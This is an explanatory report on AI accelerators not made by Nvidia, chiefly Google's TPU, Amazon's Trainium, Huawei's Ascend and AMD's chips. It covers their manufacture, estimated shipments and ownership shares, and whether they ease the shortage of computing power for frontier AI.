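# AI chips not made by Nvidia, and whether they relieve the shortage of computing power for frontier AI

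## What an AI accelerator is, how it is made, and what relieving the shortage would mean

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that does the large matrix multiplications of AI models quickly and in parallel. Companies use accelerators for training, which produces a model, and for inference, which runs the finished model for users. The best-known ones come from Nvidia, an American company whose chips made up over 66 percent of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research organisation that estimates chip production from company accounts and analysts' reports.)

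Nvidia's chips have been scarce since 2023. Other companies have their own accelerators, including Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Amazon's Trainium, Ascend from the Chinese company Huawei, and Instinct from Nvidia's American rival AMD. Most of these chips come out of the same few factories, so whether they add to the world's computing power depends on how they are made.

### What the chip does

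A language model is a very large set of numbers called weights, and producing text means repeatedly multiplying those weights by other numbers. An accelerator performs many thousands of these operations at a time, while an ordinary processor performs only a few.

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the programmable type of accelerator that Nvidia and AMD sell. It has thousands of small cores that run the same instruction on different data, and Nvidia has added Tensor Cores, units that only do matrix multiplication. Programmers can use a GPU for almost any parallel job, and they first built most AI software on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. A TPU is much less general. Its core is a systolic array, a grid of multiply-and-add units through which numbers flow in step. According to *How to Think About TPUs*, a guide for programmers, the chip loads weights from its main memory into a small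 buffer and then into the array, which does around 200 trillion multiply-adds a second. A TPU uses less of its silicon for control circuitry than a GPU does, but a model that needs an operation the designers did not foresee may run badly on it. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, conclude that purpose-built chips do best on stable, high-volume work, while GPUs remain the flexible default.

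Speed at arithmetic is often not what limits inference. Take a model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, so 140 gigabytes in all. To produce one word-fragment (a token) for one user, the chip has to read every weight from memory once and do about two operations with it. On Nvidia's H200, which reads 4.8 terabytes a second, the reading takes about 29 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes about 0.14 milliseconds. The arithmetic units therefore stand idle more than 99 percent of the time, unless the operator serves many users at once and so gets more work out of each reading. Patel and Singh put the general rule as a ceiling on throughput:

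$$\text{throughput} \le \min(P_{\text{peak}},\; B \cdot I)$$

Here $P_{\text{peak}}$ is the chip's top arithmetic speed, $B$ is its memory bandwidth and $I$ is the number of operations the task performs per byte it reads. Generating text has a low $I$, so bandwidth limits the speed. Reading in a long prompt and training both have a high $I$, the latter because it processes large batches of text at once. Training also needs fast links among thousands of chips. A chip can therefore replace Nvidia's well in one of these jobs but poorly in another.

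### From design to data centre

Nvidia's B200, a GPU that began shipping in late 2024, illustrates the steps in making an accelerator. Nvidia's own engineers design the circuits for a particular process node, a generation of manufacturing technology named in nanometres. Newer nodes fit more transistors on a chip. Google sets the overall architecture of its chips, and the chip company Broadcom does the physical design and places the manufacturing orders. Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna Labs, gets design help from two outside firms, Marvell and Alchip.

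The design then goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) is the foundry for nearly every leading accelerator. Huawei is the main exception. US export controls cut it off from TSMC, so it now relies on a separate Chinese supply chain around the foundry SMIC. TSMC prints the circuits onto 12-inch silicon discs called wafers, using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can supply. It then cuts each wafer into dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. A B200 needs two dies, each about 800 square millimetres. Dies that large often have defects, and Epoch AI assumes that around 60 percent are usable.

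Meanwhile, a memory company makes the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies that feed data to the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce almost all of it. They ship the stacks to TSMC, which mounts them beside the processor dies on a thin silicon layer with far denser wiring than ordinary packaging allows. This packaging process is called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). If the finished package fails its tests, even because of one bad joint, TSMC cannot recover the processor dies or the memory, which are the most expensive parts. Epoch AI estimates that testing and cutting the wafer takes one to four weeks, and that packaging, final assembly and further testing take about eight more.

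Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* attributes $2,900 of that cost to HBM and $1,100 to packaging. The processor dies account for less than 15 percent. A rival with a better processor still has to buy memory and packaging, which were the parts in shortest supply in 2025.

Server makers then mount the packages on boards with ordinary processors, power supplies and cooling. A scale-up network, such as Nvidia's NVLink, connects a group of accelerators closely enough that they work almost as one, and slower networks connect the groups. One chip draws around 1,000 watts, and a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its accelerators when its other equipment is included. Finished chips can sit in storage for lack of a building or a grid connection. According to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington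 think tank CNAS, power for data centres was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, but chip production became the tightest constraint in 2026.

### Who buys the chips, and how to count them

Nvidia and AMD sell merchant chips, which any buyer may order. TPUs and Trainium began as in-house chips, which a cloud company designs mainly for its own data centres. The company may also rent or sell some to customers, and Google now sells some TPUs. Most companies with in-house chips are hyperscalers, the few largest cloud companies.

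This difference makes prices hard to compare. Amazon pays about $4,000 for a Trainium2, according to an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis cited in *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), while an H100, Nvidia's flagship of 2022, sold for more than $20,000. Trainium2 has about two-thirds of the H100's rated arithmetic speed, so it costs much less per unit of speed. But the $4,000 is close to a production cost, and Nvidia's price includes its profit. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's gross margin on the B200 at about 80 percent. Most of Amazon's saving probably comes from avoiding that margin, and only a little from cheaper manufacture.

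Companies and analysts measure supply in chips, dollars, gigawatts or H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip's computing capacity in H100e is its peak 8-bit operations per second divided by those of one H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts a seventh-generation TPU as about 2.3 H100e. The choice of unit can greatly change how the supplies of two chips compare. The table compares shipments of Trainium2 and Nvidia's B300 in the third quarter of 2025, using Epoch AI's estimates from January 2026.

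| Measure | Trainium2 | Nvidia B300 | Trainium2 relative to B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 575,000 | 541,000 | 106% |
| Computing capacity (H100e) | 388,000 | 1,367,000 | 28% |
| Rated power of the chips | 0.29 GW | 0.76 GW | 38% |
| Price paid | $2.3 billion | $23.3 billion | 10% |

Amazon shipped more Trainium2 chips than Nvidia shipped of its newest model, but Amazon's chips had little more than a quarter of the computing capacity. Dollar figures make Trainium2 look even smaller because they compare Amazon's price, which is close to cost, with Nvidia's full price.

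Gigawatt figures need the most care because they are often the only numbers given for large computing deals. Suppose a deal covers one gigawatt of total data-centre power, and half of that reaches the accelerators. At the chips' rated power, that half could run about 360,000 B300s (about 900,000 H100e) or a million Trainium2s (about 670,000 H100e). Some announcements do not make clear whether the gigawatt covers the whole site or only the computing equipment, and this difference can change the estimate much more than the choice of chip.

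H100e is the best of these units for comparing computing power, but it measures only theoretical arithmetic speed and leaves out memory. The H200 counts as one H100e because it does arithmetic no faster than an H100, yet it reads memory 43 percent faster and can generate text correspondingly faster. The omission matters for worldwide totals too. According to a November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

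### How the shortage began

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and within months companies were ordering far more accelerators than TSMC could package. In September 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, blamed a shortage of CoWoS packaging capacity and said the company could meet about 80 percent of its customers' needs, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC*. TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years* (2023) reported that demand for CoWoS had suddenly tripled.

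TSMC expanded its CoWoS capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The shortage still outlasted Liu's estimate of eighteen months, because demand kept growing and because memory and then advanced wafers also ran short. CNAS attributes part of the shortage to chipmakers' caution. They had overbuilt after the pandemic, when customers placed double orders, and the memory industry has a long record of booms that ended in bankruptcies. TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in both 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. A new factory takes two to four years to build, so those decisions still limited supply in 2026.

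### Three tests of relief

"Relieving the shortage" can mean at least three things, and an alternative chip may achieve one without the others.

- **The total test:** does the chip raise the world's total computing power for AI?
- **The buyer test:** does it give a particular buyer more computing power than that buyer could otherwise get?
- **The price test:** does it lower the price of computing power for buyers in general?

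Each test compares the world with the chip to a world without it, and nobody can observe that second world directly. An invented example shows how the tests can give different answers. Suppose one packaging line can finish 100 chips a month and nobody can expand it this year. A single merchant seller uses the whole line, and each of its chips provides one unit of computing power. A lab called Alder gets 30 of the chips each month, and all other buyers together get 70.

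Alder now designs its own chip, which is slightly worse at 0.8 units, and reserves 20 of the 100 places on the line for it. The seller makes 80 chips instead of 100 and still sends Alder 30 percent of them, which is 24. Alder ends up with 24 + (20 × 0.8) = 40 units, a third more than before, so its chip passes the buyer test. But the other buyers get 56 units instead of 70, and the world's total falls from 100 to 96, so the chip fails the total test.

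This result holds for a range of numbers. If Alder's chip provides $r$ units, the world's total is $80 + 20r$ and Alder's own supply is $24 + 20r$. The total rises only if $r$ is above 1, but Alder gains if $r$ is above 0.3. A lab can thus have good reason to build a chip much worse than the one it already buys. This does depend on the seller continuing to supply Alder. If the seller cut Alder off completely, Alder would gain only if $r$ were above 1.5.

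TSMC turned down requests for extra production from both Nvidia and Broadcom, which wanted it for Google's TPUs, according to a report by The Information cited in Maruccia's *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom*. While TSMC is turning down extra orders from both, making more TPUs may well mean making fewer GPUs.

Real supply is less rigid than Alder's packaging line, and a chip can pass the total test in several ways. It may get more computing power out of each scarce part ($r$ above 1). It may use a factory that would not otherwise make AI chips, as Huawei's chips do. Or it may avoid a scarce part, though it then usually needs more of something else. The inference chip from the start-up Groq uses no HBM and keeps its data on the processor die, but each die holds so little that Patel and Singh estimate it takes about 576 chips to serve one 70-billion-weight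 model.

AI companies can also take capacity from other industries. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026) reports SemiAnalysis's calculation that a quarter of the 3 nm wafers now going to smartphones could make about 700,000 of Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million seventh-generation TPUs. Either would increase the computing power available for AI if there were enough memory and packaging. The TPUs would provide about 3.5 million H100e in total, so by this measure they would be the better use of the wafers only if one Rubin provided less than about 5 H100e.

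The total supply of computing power can change over several years. Suppliers hold back on expanding partly because they doubt that demand will last, and firm orders from more companies might persuade them to build sooner. A chip that doesn't increase the total supply in its first year could therefore do so in its fourth.

The price test is hard to apply to in-house chips because they often have no market price. If Amazon pays less for Trainium2 than it would for Nvidia's chips and keeps the difference, nobody else's costs change. The rental price of an older chip is a better guide, since it normally falls as newer hardware arrives. CNAS found in May 2026 that an H100 cost more to rent than it had several years earlier. This is strong evidence of scarcity, but weaker evidence that the alternatives fail to relieve the shortage, because the rental price might have risen further without TPUs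 and Trainium.

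## How much AI computing power each chip designer supplies

Nvidia supplied about two-thirds of the AI computing power that chip designers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and Google supplied about 18 percent with its TPUs, or roughly half of the rest. Epoch AI estimates that the total was equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly half of it sold in 2025.

New chips split in a similar way. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives these shipments for the fourth quarter of 2025:

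| Designer | Shipments (H100e) | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 66% |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% |

Chip designers rarely publish how many chips they ship, so most of these numbers are inferred. These estimates are good enough to show that Nvidia comes first and Google second, but not to show whether AMD shipped more than Amazon.

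### How Epoch AI estimates the numbers

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold from the revenue Nvidia reports each quarter for AI computing hardware. It divides that revenue among chip models, using comments from Nvidia's earnings calls, and then divides each model's share by an estimated average price, such as $38,000 to $49,000 for a B300 in its usual server form. Outsiders can check the estimates against some totals that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed in late 2025. He said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell GPUs (mainly the B200 and B300) outside China. Epoch AI's estimates are 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs. Using Huang's figures instead would raise Nvidia's total computing power by somewhat under a million H100 equivalents.

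Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2025 fiscal year. About 65 percent of that came from custom accelerators and the rest from networking. Epoch AI attributes roughly 90 percent of the accelerator revenue, or about $12 billion, to Google. It estimates that the processor die, memory, packaging and other parts of a seventh-generation TPU (TPU v7) cost about $5,000 in total. It also assumes that Broadcom's gross margin is around 60 percent, which gives a price of $5,000 / (1 − 0.6), or $12,500, close to Epoch AI's median estimate of $12,000.

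The estimate is weakest on the mix of TPU generations. At Epoch AI's prices, a billion dollars buys about 73,000 H100e of the v5e, a cheap inference chip from 2023, or about 226,000 H100e of its successor, the v6e. In January 2026 Epoch AI revised its model so that new generations replaced old ones faster. This raised the estimated number of TPUs by only 5 percent but their estimated computing capacity by 36 percent.

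Epoch AI made a much larger error with Trainium. In January 2026 it estimated that Amazon had shipped about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, and noted in its table that it was "relatively confident" of more than 2 million. One line of evidence came from two large Amazon sites built for the AI lab Anthropic. Satellite images and company statements suggested that these sites held about a million chips, but Epoch AI had to guess what share of Trainium2 chips was elsewhere to estimate Amazon's total. In February Amazon said that 1.4 million had "landed", and Epoch AI adopted that figure in March. This lowered its Trainium2 estimate by about 740,000 H100e, which is more than it estimates Huawei shipped in all of 2025.

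The earlier comparison between Trainium2 and the B300 used the January estimates, so the revision changes it too. The new total implies that Amazon shipped about 325,000 Trainium2 chips in the third quarter of 2025, not 575,000. That is fewer than the number of B300s Nvidia shipped, and the Trainium2 chips had about 16 percent of the B300s' combined computing capacity.

Epoch AI has the least confidence in its Trainium estimates. Amazon's disclosure gives a fairly reliable total for Trainium2, but the split between quarters depends on analysts' charts. As of February 2026, the count also had no figure for Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025.

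Epoch AI bases its Huawei estimate on figures from other analysts, who disagree. It assumes about 600,000 of the Ascend 910C and 200,000 of the older 910B in 2025, which is close to SemiAnalysis's projection. Together these equal 530,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90 percent range of 450,000 to 620,000. That range looks too narrow, because the research firm Bernstein expected 350,000 of each chip, or about 390,000 H100e, and the US Commerce Department put the total at 200,000 chips.

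AMD reports revenue from its AI chips together with revenue from its server processors, so Epoch AI has to estimate the AI chips' share before dividing by price to get the number of chips sold. For most chips in the count, the 90 percent range runs from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate.

### Chips, dollars and power give different shares

A TPU v7 can do 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). An H100 can do about 1,980 trillion, so one million TPU v7s count as 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

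The shares below are for the third quarter of 2024, calculated by each measure from Epoch AI's January 2026 table. They leave out Amazon because its rows in that version of the table predate the correction.

| Measure | Nvidia | Google | AMD | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 57% | 30% | 8% | 6% |
| Computing capacity (H100e) | 68% | 15% | 14% | 4% |
| Rated power of the chips | 66% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
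| Price paid | 81% | 7% | 5% | 6% |

Google had 30 percent of the chips because it was still buying large numbers of the v5e, which has a fifth of an H100's speed. Nvidia had 81 percent of the spending because its customers paid about $28,000 per H100e, while Google paid about $11,500 and AMD's customers about $9,000. Huawei's customers paid the most, about $39,000, in a market where US export controls kept out the best foreign chips. Nvidia's share of computing power is therefore smaller than its share of revenue but larger than its share of chips. Tom's Hardware gives Nvidia a 70 percent market share in May 2026 without saying which of these it measures, so the figure means little.

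Designers' shares of power come closest here to their shares of computing capacity, but how closely the two match depends on which chips are on sale. Newer chips usually do more arithmetic per watt, so a designer switching between chip generations can have quite different shares by the two measures.

### Where peak speed misleads

H100e ignores memory, so it undervalues chips that have a lot of memory relative to their speed. Trainium2 has about as much memory as an H100 but counts as only two-thirds of one, which understates its value for jobs that mainly need room to store a model. The TPU v7 reads 7.37 terabytes a second from memory, about 2.2 times the H100's rate, so its rating of 2.3 is fair in terms of memory speed. The Ascend 910C's rating is less certain because Huawei has not published an 8-bit speed for the chip, and Epoch AI assumes it is double the 16-bit speed.

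The distortion is largest for Nvidia's own Blackwell chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index to the chips sold so far. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent, with 262,000 tokens of earlier text already in memory and about 1,000 new tokens to process per request. It accounts for memory, links between chips and support for arithmetic with fewer than 8 bits.

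A GB300 (a B300 in Nvidia's own server design) has 8 times the capacity of an H200 by this index, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com. Its peak 8-bit speed is only about 2.5 times that of the H200. In mid-2026 Blackwell chips had 50 percent of the world's peak computing capacity but 73 percent of its agentic inference capacity. The TPU v7 had about 14 percent of the agentic inference capacity.

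So H100e probably understates Nvidia's lead in running agents, but it is uncertain by how much, because the index models the hardware and ignores software quality. In a test with Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, the GB300 reached about half of its predicted throughput. If TPUs come closer to their predicted throughput, Nvidia's real lead is smaller than the index implies.

### Chips outside the count

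Epoch AI leaves out several smaller programmes, which it thinks together hold less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its in-house MTIA chips. Most are probably early models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. If Meta had deployed 300,000, each a tenth as fast as an H100, they would add 30,000 H100e, or 0.15 percent of the stock. Microsoft has deployed some of its in-house Maia chips but has disclosed little about them. Intel aimed to sell 200,000 to 250,000 of its Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each with specifications roughly equal to an H100's, but it wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory in mid-2025.

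Epoch AI now counts Cambricon, a Chinese designer that uses the foundry SMIC. Cambricon sold about 110,000 units of its main AI chip in 2025. At 0.26 H100e each, these add just 29,000 H100e.

The custom chips Broadcom helps make may soon matter more. By September 2026, Broadcom had begun shipping OpenAI's first in-house chip, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, said shipments for both OpenAI and Meta were increasing, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. Neither account gives volumes, but Broadcom's revenue suggests how quickly they could grow. The company forecast $21.7 billion from AI chips and networking for the next quarter, more than in all of fiscal 2025. If OpenAI and Meta together accounted for 5 percent of that and paid as much per H100e as Google pays for the TPU v7, they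 would receive about 210,000 H100e in a quarter, nearly as much as Amazon shipped at the end of 2025.

This also makes TPUs harder to count. The more customers Broadcom has, the less its revenue reveals about Google.

### Who owns the stock

Five hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owned the most because of its TPUs. An article reposted on longform.social gives Epoch AI's estimates for the other four, in H100 equivalents: just under 3.5 million for Microsoft, about 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle. If the world total is about 20 million, Google has around 5 million.

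About three-quarters of Google's computing power comes from TPUs. They make up 18 percent of the world's stock, or about 3.6 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that Google has also bought 8 to 9 percent of Nvidia's data-centre products, which adds a little over a million H100e. TPUs account for a smaller share of Google's spending. Google paid $12–13 billion for them in 2025, while 9 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue would be about $18 billion. The real gap is smaller, because the Nvidia figure includes networking equipment and the TPU figure does not. Google keeps buying GPUs partly because they are still the most popular choice among its cloud customers. One industry analyst also claims that Google could not get enough TPUs and had to buy GPUs instead. If so, Google still depends on Nvidia when TPUs are in short supply, despite having the largest alternative chip programme.

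Amazon depends more on Nvidia. Its 1.4 million Trainium2 chips equal about 940,000 H100e, less than two-fifths of the computing power it owns. Microsoft and Meta rely mainly on Nvidia. Outside these five companies, CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, had about 850,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and Elon Musk's AI company xAI had about 550,000.

Ownership is a poor guide to who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent most of it from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Ownership of TPUs is starting to spread beyond Google, which delivered the first ones to customers' own data centres in the second quarter of 2026, according to Network World's *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*.

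Chinese firms own roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing power. By the end of 2025 they had bought about 400,000 H100e from Nvidia through official channels, and Huawei supplied about 710,000 more in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in another 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia's chips over the same two years. The total is 1.4 to 2.7 million H100e, or 7 to 14 percent of the world's supply, with most of the uncertainty coming from smuggling. Epoch AI separately estimates from customs records that China accounts for about 10 percent of the computing power added since 2022, and the United States for 72 percent. These figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

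### Whether the rivals are gaining

Nvidia's rivals shipped far more computing power at the end of 2025 than in 2024, but as a group they hardly gained any share. Excluding Amazon, Nvidia supplied 72, 69 and 68 percent of the computing power shipped in the first three quarters of 2024, and 69 percent in the fourth quarter of 2025.

Google's share among these four designers rose from 15 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 23 percent in the fourth quarter of 2025, as its quarterly shipments grew more than fivefold. Nvidia's shipments grew 3.6-fold and AMD's by only a third, so AMD's share fell from 14 to 5 percent. Part of that fall is an artefact of AMD's 2024 figures, which include tens of thousands of chips for El Capitan, a US government supercomputer that is not mainly for AI. AMD also faced weak demand for one of its 2025 models and lost sales in China because of export controls.

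Nvidia still added the most computing power. Over those five quarters its quarterly shipments rose by 2.1 million H100e and Google's by 0.8 million.

Google's supply of computing power kept growing in 2026, but its share of the total may not have. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter. Their combined capacity was about 2 million H100e, twice that of the quarter before. You also reports, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that trend held, all designers together shipped about 9 million H100e in the third quarter, and Google's share was still 22 percent. If growth slowed and the total was only 7 million H100e, Google's share was 29 percent. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown,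 though they aren't statistically significant, and thinks they may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July.

A forecast that Tom's Hardware reported in May 2026 shows in-house chips gaining share while GPU sales also grow. Servers with custom chips would make up 27.8 percent of AI server shipments in 2026. Shipments of custom chips would grow by 44.6 percent and those of merchant GPUs by 16.1 percent, which would imply that the custom-chip share was about 24 percent in 2025. But the forecast counts a server full of weaker chips the same as one full of B300s, so the shift in computing power could be smaller.

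## Google's TPU: from an internal chip to one sold to competitors

The TPU is the only alternative to Nvidia's chips that supplies more than a tenth of the world's AI computing power. Google announced the first version in May 2016 and used it to run trained models for its own services. TPU v2, released a year later, could also be used for training. Google later rented TPUs to cloud customers, and in the second quarter of 2026 it began recording revenue from selling them outright. Some of its customers compete with it in AI models or cloud computing, and Google supplies them while it is short of computing power itself.

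### How the chip works

A TPU does most of its arithmetic in systolic arrays. Each cell of an array holds one weight. Inputs enter from the left and move one cell to the right at each tick of the chip's clock, while running totals move down. Suppose an array has four cells, with the weights 3 and 1 in the top row and 2 and 4 in the bottom row. The top row's input is 5, and the bottom row's input is 6, which enters one tick later.

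1. The top-left cell multiplies 5 by 3 and sends 15 down. It also passes the 5 to the right.
2. The bottom-left cell multiplies 6 by 2, adds the 15 and outputs 27. Meanwhile the top-right cell multiplies 5 by 1 and sends 5 down.
3. The bottom-right cell multiplies 6 by 4, adds the 5 and outputs 29.

The chip reads each input from memory once but uses it twice, and it never has to store the intermediate totals. In TPU v2's 128-by-128 arrays, each input served 128 cells. This saves a lot of energy, because fetching a number from memory takes far more energy than multiplying it. But small matrices waste the hardware. Ironwood (TPU v7), from 2025, has arrays of 256 by 256 cells, and a 100-by-100 matrix would fill only 15 percent of one.

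The arrays also need a steady supply of data. Many processors use caches, small fast memories whose circuits automatically keep recently used data. A TPU leaves this job to software, as *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), by Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and two of their colleagues at Google, explains. The compiler, which translates a model into instructions for the chip, schedules in advance when each block of numbers should move from HBM into a working memory on the chip. A separate unit copies in the next block while the arrays process the current one. Scheduling in advance makes timing predictable, but the arrays sit idle if the schedule is poor.

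### How thousands of chips work as one

Google connects its training chips into pods. Each Ironwood chip has six links to neighbouring chips, and each link carries 100 gigabytes a second in each direction. The chips form a torus, a three-dimensional grid whose opposite faces connect. Every chip has its own router, so the pod needs no separate switch chips to pass data along. But data for a distant chip has to pass through others. If the 4,096 chips of a TPU v4 pod form a 16 × 16 × 16 grid, the longest trip takes 24 steps. The layout therefore suits exchanges between neighbours better than traffic from every chip to every other.

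A grid like this is also vulnerable to failures. Every four TPUs depend on one ordinary server, their host, and an Ironwood pod has 2,304 hosts. A training job on a fixed block of 2,048 chips needs 512 of them. If each host works 99.9 percent of the time and hosts fail independently, all 512 would be working only about 60 percent of the time.

Since TPU v4, Google has built its pods from cubes of 64 chips. Each cube fits in one rack and is wired electrically inside. Optical links run from the cube's faces to switches that contain tiny movable mirrors. Google can tilt these mirrors in milliseconds to connect cubes from anywhere in the pod into a complete torus. When a host fails, a spare cube replaces the one that host belongs to. An Ironwood pod has 144 cubes. Four jobs of 2,048 chips each use 128 of them and leave 16 spare, while at 99.9 percent host reliability only two or three cubes would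 be down at any time.

The switches also let Google use chips sooner. A TPU v3 pod was unusable until all 1,024 chips and their cables were in place, so one late part delayed the whole pod. Google can now start using each cube as soon as its 64 chips and their cables pass testing. In a shortage, when parts often arrive late, this gives Google more usable computing power from the same number of chips.

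Some faulty chips give wrong answers instead of crashing, which can damage a model during training without anyone noticing. Ironwood has a built-in self-test for its arrays. It also repeats a random sample of other calculations when the circuits would otherwise be idle and compares the results. According to Jouppi and colleagues, these checks have found defective chips that every other test had missed.

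The best evidence that all this works is goodput, the share of potential training progress that remains after failures and recovery. Google reported 93 percent for Gemini 2.5, which it trained on several 8,960-chip pods in more than one data centre, compared with 97 percent for Gemini 1.0 at a smaller scale.

### Five generations, and what the 3,600-fold gain means

The table shows four of the five generations that Jouppi and colleagues compare.

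| | TPU v2 (2017) | TPU v4 (2021) | TPU v5p (2023) | Ironwood (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed per chip (trillion operations a second) | 46 | 275 | 459 | 2,307 |
| Peak 8-bit speed per chip (trillion operations a second) | none | none | 459 | 4,614 |
| HBM per chip (GiB) | 16 | 32 | 96 | 192 |
| HBM bandwidth per chip (GB a second) | 700 | 1,200 | 2,765 | 7,300 |
| Chips per pod | 256 | 4,096 | 8,960 | 9,216 |
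| Peak speed of a pod (TPU v2 = 1) | 1 | 100 | 350 | 3,600 |

An Ironwood pod is equivalent to about 21,000 H100s, and its chips share 1.77 petabytes of memory.

The 3,600-fold gain compares peak speeds and doesn't show how much faster a pod trains a model. An Ironwood pod has 36 times as many chips as a TPU v2 pod, and each chip is rated 100 times as fast. The comparison uses 8-bit arithmetic for Ironwood and 16-bit for TPU v2, which doubles the gain. With 16-bit arithmetic for both, the pod's peak speed is about 1,800 times as high. The pod's rated power has also risen 123-fold, so the gain per watt is about 29-fold, or 15-fold with 16-bit arithmetic for both.

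Memory bandwidth has improved much less, to about ten times that of a TPU v2 per chip. Bandwidth usually limits text generation, so each chip's gain in generating text is far smaller than its gain in peak speed.

Jouppi and colleagues put more weight on how little the design has changed, even as AI models changed. In 2016, 61 percent of Google's AI workload was an older and simpler kind of neural network. By 2026, Transformers, the type behind today's language models, made up 74 percent. When Google announced the first TPU, sceptics expected such changes to make so specialised a chip outdated, but Google handled them with more and larger versions of the same components. The SparseCores, small units for looking up data in recommendation systems, now also help chips exchange results during Transformer training.

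This is good evidence that a specialised chip can last, but Google designs both the chips and many of the models, so its researchers can avoid model designs that run badly on a TPU. An outside lab with a model built for GPUs may have a harder time.

The eighth generation consists of two chips, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. In an October 2026 announcement with Google, Oracle said an 8t pod has nearly three times the computing performance of the previous generation. If this refers to 8-bit arithmetic, a pod would be equivalent to roughly 60,000 H100s. But the announcement doesn't specify the number format, and if the comparison uses 4-bit arithmetic for the new chip, the gain at 8 bits is smaller.

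### The software route

Programs written for CUDA do not run on a TPU. Google has used its own compiler, XLA (Accelerated Linear Algebra), for every generation of its training chips. One of XLA's main functions is fusion, which combines several steps of a model so that the chip does not have to write each step's result to memory and read it back. Google's programmers first used XLA through the TensorFlow framework. They now mostly use JAX, a newer Google system, with an add-on called Pallas for parts they want to tune by hand.

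Most AI developers outside Google use PyTorch, a framework that began at Meta. In October 2026 Google released TorchTPU, open-source software that runs PyTorch on TPUs. According to ServerNews' *Oracle станет первым гиперскейлером, предлагающим Google TPU* (2026), TorchTPU works with common tools for serving models, such as vLLM and SGLang, and Google promises that teams can switch chips without rewriting their model code.

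Making a model run fast on TPUs is harder than making it run at all. OpenAI has advertised for an engineer to lead the optimisation of its frontier models on TPUs, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, so it evidently expects substantial work. Jouppi and colleagues count it as a strength that Google can tune its own models before a new TPU comes out, while outside developers have to wait for the release. This gives Google's models an advantage over those of the labs that buy its chips.

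### What Google, Broadcom and TSMC each control

Google decides what a TPU does, writes its software and chooses who gets it. But Google can't raise production by itself, because Broadcom places the orders with TSMC, which has already turned down a request for more.

Broadcom probably earns the most from each chip Google buys. Epoch AI estimates that an Ironwood costs about $5,000 to make and that Google pays around $12,500 for it, which gives Broadcom a gross profit of about $7,500. The chip has eight stacks of HBM, the same number as Nvidia's B200. If Broadcom pays $2,900 for this memory, as Nvidia does, at most $2,100 is left for TSMC and all other suppliers. TSMC would then get no more than about a sixth of the price Google pays, even though its work is the hardest to replace.

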